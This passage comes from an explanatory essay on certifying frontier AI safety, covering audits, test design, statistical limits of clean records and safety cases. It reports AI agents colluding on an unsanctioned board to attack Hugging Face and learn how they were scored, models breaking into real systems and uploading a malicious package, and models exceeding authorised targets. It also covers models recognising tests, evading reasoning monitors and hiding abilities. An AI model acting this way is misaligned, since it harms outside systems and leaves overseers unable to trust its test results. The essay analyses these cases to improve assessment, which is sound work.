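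The act does have one rule that resembles a licence. From January 2027, no large frontier developer may develop or operate a frontier model in Illinois without filing a disclosure statement and paying a fee. The statement contains names, addresses, owners and contact details, but no safety information. The penalty for failing to file it is $1,000 a day, so the rule is unlikely to delay developers. Developers must also publish a report on each new model by the time they release it, including a summary of any risk assessment, but they can prepare the report while they finish the model.

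An executive order that President Trump signed in June 2026 is a more direct source of delay. It allows the federal government to examine the most advanced systems for national security risks for up to a month before their release, Newsday reported. Developers can decline. A month's delay would use up a sixth of a six-month lead, so a company that agrees puts itself at a disadvantage unless its competitors agree too. Amodei's proposal would remove this problem by making tests compulsory for everyone above the threshold, but it could cause much longer delays, particularly if a model failed or there were too few qualified testers.

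### Public confidence and sales

Few of the people behind these measures say they will speed adoption. Among the accord's signatories, Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, came closest when he told the White House meeting that companies needed to build public confidence that the technology works as intended, Open Magazine reported. The Omidyar Network, a philanthropic organisation, wrote that SB 813 and AB 1405 would help Californians benefit from AI, and that policymakers needed to promote innovation and build public trust. Neither offered evidence that outside assessments would increase use. No developer seems to have shown that an embedded assessor won it customers, and no company will need an Illinois audit before 2028.

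The effect on sales may well be small, because the Illinois audits and Amodei's proposed tests concern catastrophes that would mostly harm people other than the buyer. A company choosing an AI system for its call centre wants to know how often the system gives customers wrong answers. Most buyers probably won't read a detailed METR report, though it might reassure a bank or government department with the expertise to understand it, and could save that buyer from repeating some of the work.

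## What a certificate would need in order to track the risk of advanced AI

An Illinois audit will show whether a developer has kept its own promises, but not how likely its models are to do serious harm. To show that, a certificate would have to meet several more requirements, each based on a way earlier certificates or tests have failed. Certifiers could meet some of these now, but nobody can yet collect enough evidence to support a low estimate of the probability of the rarest and worst harms.

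### A definite claim

Some website visitors took TRUSTe's privacy seal to mean more than it did. A certifier can avoid this by naming the harm, the use and the probability instead of merely calling a system "trustworthy", which nobody can check. For a customer-service agent, the certificate might state that the agent reveals one customer's data to another in fewer than 1 in 10,000 conversations, as long as it can access only certain databases. Buyers could compare that figure with a competitor's, and anyone could check it later by counting the leaks.

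A certificate's unit of risk matters as much as the number, because a low success rate per attempt can still make a persistent attacker almost certain to succeed. Suppose an assessor tries 300 times to get a chatbot to explain how to build a weapon, and fails every time. If these attempts resemble real ones, the assessor can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than 1 in 100 attempts would succeed. But if the true rate were 1 in 100, an attacker who also tried 300 times would have a 95 per cent chance of succeeding at least once.

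Even a fully independent assessor may carry out a vague inquiry and make no definite claims. CDT (2025), a paper from the Center for Democracy and Technology, treats independence and specificity as separate scales, so an inquiry by a company's own staff can still be precise and useful.

A certifier should also claim only what it can know. Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, suggest certifying facts such as which tools an agent can use, how it handles sensitive information and how much it may do without human approval. They doubt that anyone can usefully bound the chance that an agent will ever break a safety rule, and warn that a certificate offering such a guarantee could create a false sense of security. The Center for Democracy and Technology adds that it is hard to predict how people will use or misuse a system. A certificate should therefore list the uses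 the assessor did not examine.

Even a precise claim can be about the wrong thing. New York City's bias audits of hiring software produce exact figures, but the law seems to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much, according to CDT's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026).

### Risks before release

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test of their hacking skills. METR investigated and reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. They seem to have done so mainly to learn how OpenAI scored the test.

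Anthropic disclosed four break-ins to real outside systems by its Claude models between 30 July and 9 September. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), it explained that the models had been told they were in a simulation, but a set-up mistake had connected them to the internet. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real.

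Certifying the companies' released products would not have revealed these dangers. An assessor who examined a finished chatbot might have noticed that the model pursued its tasks recklessly, but not that the developer's test computers were connected to the internet. Brundage and colleagues propose auditing whole companies. At the higher levels of assurance in their proposal, auditors would also account for a company's computing power, because heavy unexplained use could mean that the company had trained or run a model without telling them.

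They also warn that a company may protect its trained models poorly even if its public service is secure. A thief who copied a model could run it without any of the safeguards the assessor had tested.

The certificate also has to specify the safeguards. SecureBio, which assesses biological risks from AI, tested several versions of GPT-6.2 Astra, all using the same underlying model, before its release in November 2026. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes a test of whether the model would help someone evade screening meant to prevent biological misuse. The model always refused with the full production safeguards, but an early version rarely refused when the separate filters for biological content were switched off. SecureBio reported this to OpenAI, which supplied an updated version that refused every request in the test.

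This is a good example of an outside assessor finding a weakness that a developer could fix before release. But refusing every request in a test that OpenAI already knew about is weaker evidence than refusing new requests. A developer can fix the failures listed in a report without fixing their cause, so assessors should keep some requests secret for the second round.

Some changes happen after a model leaves the developer. Chan and colleagues point out that certifying developers may achieve little if many users modify and run their own agents. If anyone can download and alter a model, an assessor would have to test how easily a user could remove its safeguards. A certificate for the original version would provide little information about the altered ones.

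### Tests that a model may recognise

Test results predict real behaviour only if the model behaves similarly outside the test. OpenAI's safety report on GPT-6.2 Astra, the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), found that the model showed more signs of detecting when it was being evaluated. In some tests, it was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

Models can also answer differently depending on who seems to be asking. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that researchers at Transluce gave models the same tasks while varying the identity of the supposed user. The effects were small on average, but models gave more cautious answers to people who appeared to work at AI companies. Older models' written reasoning sometimes showed that they had recognised the person. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, said this was no longer visible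 in newer models.

Suppose a model exceeds its instructions in 5 per cent of real tasks. If it recognises 80 per cent of tests and always behaves well in those, assessors will measure a rate of only 1 per cent. They could correct for this if they knew how often the model recognised a test, but that is hard to find out when its reasoning no longer shows whether it has recognised one.

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI built a test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its authorised target. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, did so 48 per cent of the time without its production safeguards, while GPT-6 Astra never did. The score alone cannot show whether this is a real improvement, since a model that behaved well only because it recognised the test would also score zero.

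If a model recognizes that it is being tested, that mainly undermines reassuring results. A model that breaks into a computer during a test has shown that it can, whether or not it knew it was being tested. But Anthropic's break-ins suggest that a model that wrongly believes it is in a simulation may be more reckless than one that knows its actions have real consequences. Assessors should therefore test how a model behaves both when it believes it is in a simulation and when it believes its actions are real.

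Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that auditors need to sample a model's behaviour when it does not detect that they are watching. Steinhardt objected that random samples of real use would not reveal new problems before they happened. Both methods are useful, because samples can show whether a model behaves worse in ordinary use than in tests, and tests can explore situations too dangerous to wait for in real use. Sampling real conversations also raises privacy problems, which assessors would have to settle in advance with the developer and its customers.

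### How soon a finding lapses

Recent tests of advanced models by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, show how quickly a reassuring finding can go out of date. AISI built a simulated company network called Zero Energy, with strong security and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-5.6 Sol never compromised it. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the two newer models succeeded in every completed run, without human help.

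Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the details:

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results do not measure what ordinary users could do. There were also no active defenders, and a set-up error gave the models extra access at the start.

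If a certifier had told a company, based on GPT-5.6 Sol's failures, that OpenAI's best model could not break into a network like this one, that statement would have become false when GPT-6 Astra replaced it. It would still have been true that GPT-5.6 Sol had failed, but a company protecting its network needs to know what the best model available to an attacker can do.

Tests also go out of date. AISI took five months to design, build and secure Zero Energy, and its chief executive said he had expected it to last much longer. The newest models now solve it every time, so they differ on it only in time and cost. A certifier that promises to keep testing new models therefore has to keep building harder tests. Repeating a test can be cheap by comparison. At the median cost, another 12 runs of GPT-6.2 Astra would cost about $2,000 in computing.

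Brundage and colleagues warn that changes to a system can make an audit's conclusions misleading within days or weeks. They propose that each certificate state the model version, safeguards and kind of use it covers, and lapse or be downgraded when any of these changes materially. Auditors would examine things that change slowly, such as a company's governance, once or twice a year, review major releases and incidents as they happen, and monitor fast-changing behaviour automatically.

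It is hard to decide which changes are material. Brundage and colleagues say there is no consensus on this for AI, and that even a small change, such as giving a chatbot a new tool, can create a new way to misuse it. If every change cancelled the certificate, it would rarely be valid, but if developers decided which changes mattered, they would have a reason to call most of them minor. A practical compromise would be to run a fixed set of automatic tests after every change and suspend the certificate if the results changed by more than an agreed amount.

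Monitoring after release can also show that a certificate was wrong from the start. Suppose a certifier states that an agent makes a serious mistake in at most 1 in 10,000 tasks, and the agent performs 100,000 tasks a month. If the certifier is right, the agent should make no more than about 10 serious mistakes a month on average. The chance of 20 or more in a given month would be only about 0.3 per cent, so 20 would be a good reason to suspend the certificate. This works only if somebody notices and reports the mistakes.

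Somebody also has to act on a bad result. Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026) quotes Bogen, who leads CDT's AI Governance Lab, as saying outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools". A certifier can at least withdraw its certificate, but withdrawal matters to the developer only if customers, insurers or regulators respond.

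### Testing the assessors

The repeat measurements in Gujarat showed how often pollution auditors were wrong. AI assessors are harder to check because nobody knows all the flaws in a real model. One solution is to plant a flaw and see whether the assessors find it.

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic did this in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a model to seek high scores from the automated judges that developers use in training, including by exploiting the judges' supposed errors. For instance, it had learned that the judges favoured recipes containing chocolate, so it added chocolate where it did not belong. Four teams then had three days to investigate the model without knowing what was wrong with it.

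The three teams with access to the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) and training data found the hidden objective. The fourth team, which could only send the model messages and read its replies, did not. Only one team had such limited access, so it is unclear how much of the difference was due to access, but the result is a reason for caution about certificates from assessors who can use a model only as a customer would.

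Later exercises have been less encouraging. Anthropic reported in *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) that an AI auditor identified the same hidden objective in only 13 per cent of its investigations. Combining the findings of many investigations raised the success rate to 42 per cent.

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team trained some models to hide their abilities during tests, and another team tried to identify those models but could not do so reliably. Some of them imitated a weaker model so well that they could not be identified from their answers alone. Further training on a single correct example brought out the hidden abilities, but it sometimes improved the honest models too, so using it as a detector would have produced false alarms. To use this method, an assessor also needs permission to train the model.

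Exercises like these could measure each assessor's error rate, but the existing ones are too small. If an assessor missed one of four planted flaws, its true miss rate could be between about 1 and 81 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. To show that it misses fewer than 10 per cent, it would have to find about 30 planted flaws without missing any. The exercise should also include sound models, because an assessor that failed every model would never miss a flaw.

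Suppose 10 per cent of the systems submitted for certification have a serious flaw, and an assessor misses a quarter of these but never fails a sound system. About 2.7 per cent of the systems it certifies will then be flawed, so certification cuts a buyer's risk of getting a flawed system by nearly three-quarters. But to bring that risk down to 1 in 1,000, the assessor would have to miss fewer than 1 flaw in 100, and to show that it does, it would have to catch every one of more than 300 planted flaws.

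Planted flaws may also be easier or harder to find than natural ones, and assessors may search more carefully when they know they are in an exercise. A supervisory body could reduce the second problem by mixing altered models into assessors' ordinary work without telling them which ones. Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the American body that oversees company auditors. Such a body could organise these exercises and withdraw approval from assessors that did badly.

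### What a clean record can support

A record without harm after release is evidence that a system is safe, but the record must be extremely long before it supports a low estimate of the risk of rare harms.

If serious incidents occur independently at a constant rate of r per system per year, the chance of seeing none in n system-years is e^(−rn). This chance is 5 per cent when rn is about 3, so an assessor who sees no serious incidents in n system-years can be 95 per cent confident that the yearly rate is below about 3/n. To be that confident that the rate is below 1 in 1,000, the assessor needs about 3,000 system-years without a serious incident.

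The table shows how long this would take if 30 comparable frontier systems were in use at all times.

| Claimed yearly rate per system | Clean system-years needed | Time with 30 systems |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 in 10 | 30 | 1 year |
| Below 1 in 100 | 300 | 10 years |
| Below 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 100 years |
| Below 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 1,000 years |

If one incident happened, supporting a rate below 1 in 1,000 would take about 4,700 system-years instead of 3,000.

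Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the research organisation RAND made the same kind of calculation for self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). American roads had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven, so a fleet of self-driving cars would have to cover about 275 million miles without a death to show that it was at least as safe as human drivers. With 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour, that would take about 12.5 years.

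The problem is worse for frontier AI, because developers replace their models long before such a record could accumulate, and clean years with an old model are limited evidence about a more capable one. Products built on the same model are also not independent, because they may all have the same flaw. A year of clean use across ten of them may amount to little more than one system-year of evidence. A record can also look clean because nobody noticed an incident or traced it to the system. If investigators could trace only half of all incidents to the system that caused them, it would take 6,000 apparently clean system-years to support the 1 in 1,000 claim.

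Counting conversations instead of years does not solve the problem. Three billion conversations without a catastrophe would support a rate below 1 in a billion conversations, but at 10 billion conversations a year, that could still mean up to 10 catastrophes a year.

Evidence of danger accumulates much faster than evidence of safety. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, so we can be 95 per cent confident that it would succeed in more than 78 per cent of similar runs. A few days of tests can therefore justify refusing a certificate, but if the harm is rare, decades of use may not be enough to grant one.

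### Near misses and structured safety arguments

Near misses are more common than catastrophes, so they can provide evidence sooner. Suppose every catastrophe of a certain kind begins with an AI system escaping from its test environment, and 1 escape in 100 leads to catastrophe. If there are three escapes in 100 system-years, the upper limit on the escape rate is about 0.078 a year at 95 per cent confidence. The limit on the catastrophe rate would then be about 0.00078 a year, which is less than 1 in 1,000. This takes 100 system-years of observation instead of 3,000.

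The weak point is the assumption that only 1 escape in 100 leads to catastrophe. Experience alone could support that figure only after about 300 escapes without a catastrophe, and that many escapes would be a much more urgent problem than certification. The proportion may also rise as models become more capable. If each escape became three times as likely to lead to catastrophe, a developer could halve the number of escapes and still face a higher overall risk.

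Even so, near misses are useful for finding particular weaknesses. The break-ins of 2026 showed that some test environments were not isolated, and that models could act recklessly when they believed nothing was real. Other developers can check for both problems, but they can learn of them only if companies report their near misses. A certifier should therefore not automatically punish a company for reporting one, because the companies with the best records might then be those that report least.

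A structured safety argument, or safety case, sets out why a system should be safe and supports each step with evidence. An argument about an AI agent might hold that serious harm requires three things to happen in the same incident:

1. The agent attempts something dangerous.
2. The monitoring system misses it.
3. The barriers around the agent fail to stop it.

If the yearly chance of an attempt is 1 in 10, monitoring misses 1 attempt in 10, and the barriers fail to stop 1 in 20 of the attempts it misses, the chance of harm is 1 in 2,000 a year. Assessors can test each figure far more easily than they can wait for 6,000 system-years without harm. They can also use the argument to decide where to look and to identify which finding would show that the system was less safe than claimed.

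But multiplying the figures is valid only if the barriers still fail just 1 time in 20 when monitoring has failed. An agent clever enough to evade the monitor may also be good at getting past the barriers. If the barriers failed half the time in such cases, the yearly risk would be 1 in 200. The rating agencies went wrong by neglecting this kind of link between failures.

The whole argument could also be wrong. Suppose an assessor sees a 2 per cent chance of a basic error, such as an overlooked route to harm, and thinks the yearly risk would be 1 in 10 in that case. The overall risk is then about 1 in 400, and most of it comes from the possibility of error, so more precise tests of the monitor would hardly change it. Safety arguments can expose weak assumptions and justify better precautions, but they cannot support a very low probability unless assessors have good reason to think such errors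 are very rare.

### What CDT and the Ada Lovelace Institute would add

These requirements concern how accurately a certifier measures a risk. CDT, which has set out eight factors it considers necessary for effective third-party assessment, also raises a broader concern about which risks get measured. It warns that a badly designed system could overlook the most important causes of harm, neglect the harms that affect people most, or protect AI companies more than the public. CDT has also noted, according to Broadband Breakfast, that industry proposals mostly concern catastrophes and may miss harm to civil rights. A certifier could measure the chance of a biological attack perfectly and still ignore discrimination by hiring tools. Better statistics would not correct that choice, so people outside the AI industry should have a say in which harms a certificate covers.

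*Going pro?* (Groves, Winecoff and Bogen, 2025), a study from the Ada Lovelace Institute and CDT, also looks at what assessors need to know. It draws on interviews with 15 people who have experience of AI assurance, evaluation, standards or training. They agreed that assessors need technical knowledge, an understanding of the law and experience of risk management, but they didn't agree on how much of each. The study recommends professional certificates with separate tracks, because assessing a bank's AI takes different knowledge from assessing a social network's. It also recommends that policymakers support training and that the profession develop strong ethical norms.

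The interviewees' proposals would help buyers avoid obviously unqualified assessors, but qualifications did not keep Gujarat's auditors honest. The interviewees also warned that certifying assessors might not make assurance more effective. Partnership on AI recommends regular assessments of competence. These could be much more informative if they included exercises with planted flaws, because the share of flaws an assessor finds is better evidence of its competence than a completed training course.

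Chiodo thinks an audit team needs an expert for every role on the development team, because otherwise nobody can examine the work done in that role. This would make small, general-purpose assessors unsuitable for frontier models. He also says auditors need access to people more than to documents, since a million documents can be as useless as none. But Lilian Edwards, a law professor whom Krywko also interviewed, called placing auditors among a company's staff "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Rotating assessors between companies might reduce this risk, although each new assessor would need time to learn how the company worked.

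There is also little evidence about whether good procedures lead to safe systems. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) presents an assessment of both how an organisation builds a system and how well the system works. The researchers tried it on a company's tool for labelling documents and a public agency's tool for allocating housing support, and asked six experts for their opinions. The results were promising, but they say large, long-term studies are still needed. They also assumed, without testing, that better procedures lead to better systems. Until someone tests this, a certificate for procedures is a weak basis for any claim about the probability of harm.

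### Whether such demands would halt deployment

Taken literally, requiring proof that catastrophe is extremely unlikely would stop the release of every frontier model, since none has close to 3,000 clean system-years. This would deprive people of useful systems and could leave worse ones in use. In OpenAI's test, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorised target nearly half the time, while GPT-6 Astra never did. If regulators had blocked GPT-6 Astra until it had a long safety record, customers would have kept using the model that behaved worse in that test. However, GPT-6 Astra was much better at breaking into networks, so keeping the older model might still have been safer overall.

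Most uses of AI do not need such strong evidence. An assessor can check a hiring tool on a few thousand past applications, and a drafting tool whose mistakes are easy to spot may need no certificate. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says the right mix of assessments depends partly on how close a model is to dangerous levels of capability and how people will use it. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance, with rough estimates of their costs.

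| Level | Typical length | Estimated cost | What assessors could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months | $300,000–$600,000 | Hidden systems, or gaps between a company's documents and its practice |
| 2, moderate | Months | $1 million or more | Problems in areas they did not sample, or sophisticated fraud |
| 3, high | Several years | Several million dollars a year | Extremely sophisticated deception |
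| 4, very high | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | Completely new methods of evasion |

They recommend the first level for all frontier AI and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. Even at $600,000, a first-level audit would cost the smallest company covered by the Illinois audit rule about 0.1 per cent of its revenue. A small developer would find it much harder to afford.

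Assessments need not take long either. SecureBio received access to GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October, delivered its first findings four days later and finished its report on 13 November, four days before the model's release. AISI completed its tests of the same model in four days. Both assessments covered only particular dangers, but they show that useful checks can fit into a release schedule of weeks.

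Scaling a certificate's requirements to the risk means that someone must first estimate the risk, and a model that hid its abilities could qualify for a light assessment that was unlikely to expose them. The level of assessment should therefore also depend on factors a model cannot hide, such as the computing power used to train it, how many people will use it, and which tools and computers it can control. A developer could then release a model with few permissions to a small group and expand access as evidence accumulated, much as Utah is doing with its AI prescriber.

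This works less well for a model that could cause a catastrophe even in a small release. Brundage and colleagues say that the two highest levels of assurance are not yet feasible, so the strongest assessments are unavailable for the models where they matter most. A certifier can test particular safeguards and report what it found, but it cannot honestly certify that the chance of catastrophe is below 1 in 1,000 a year. Deciding whether to release the model anyway means deciding how much risk to impose on the public, and a certifier lacks the evidence and the authority to do that.
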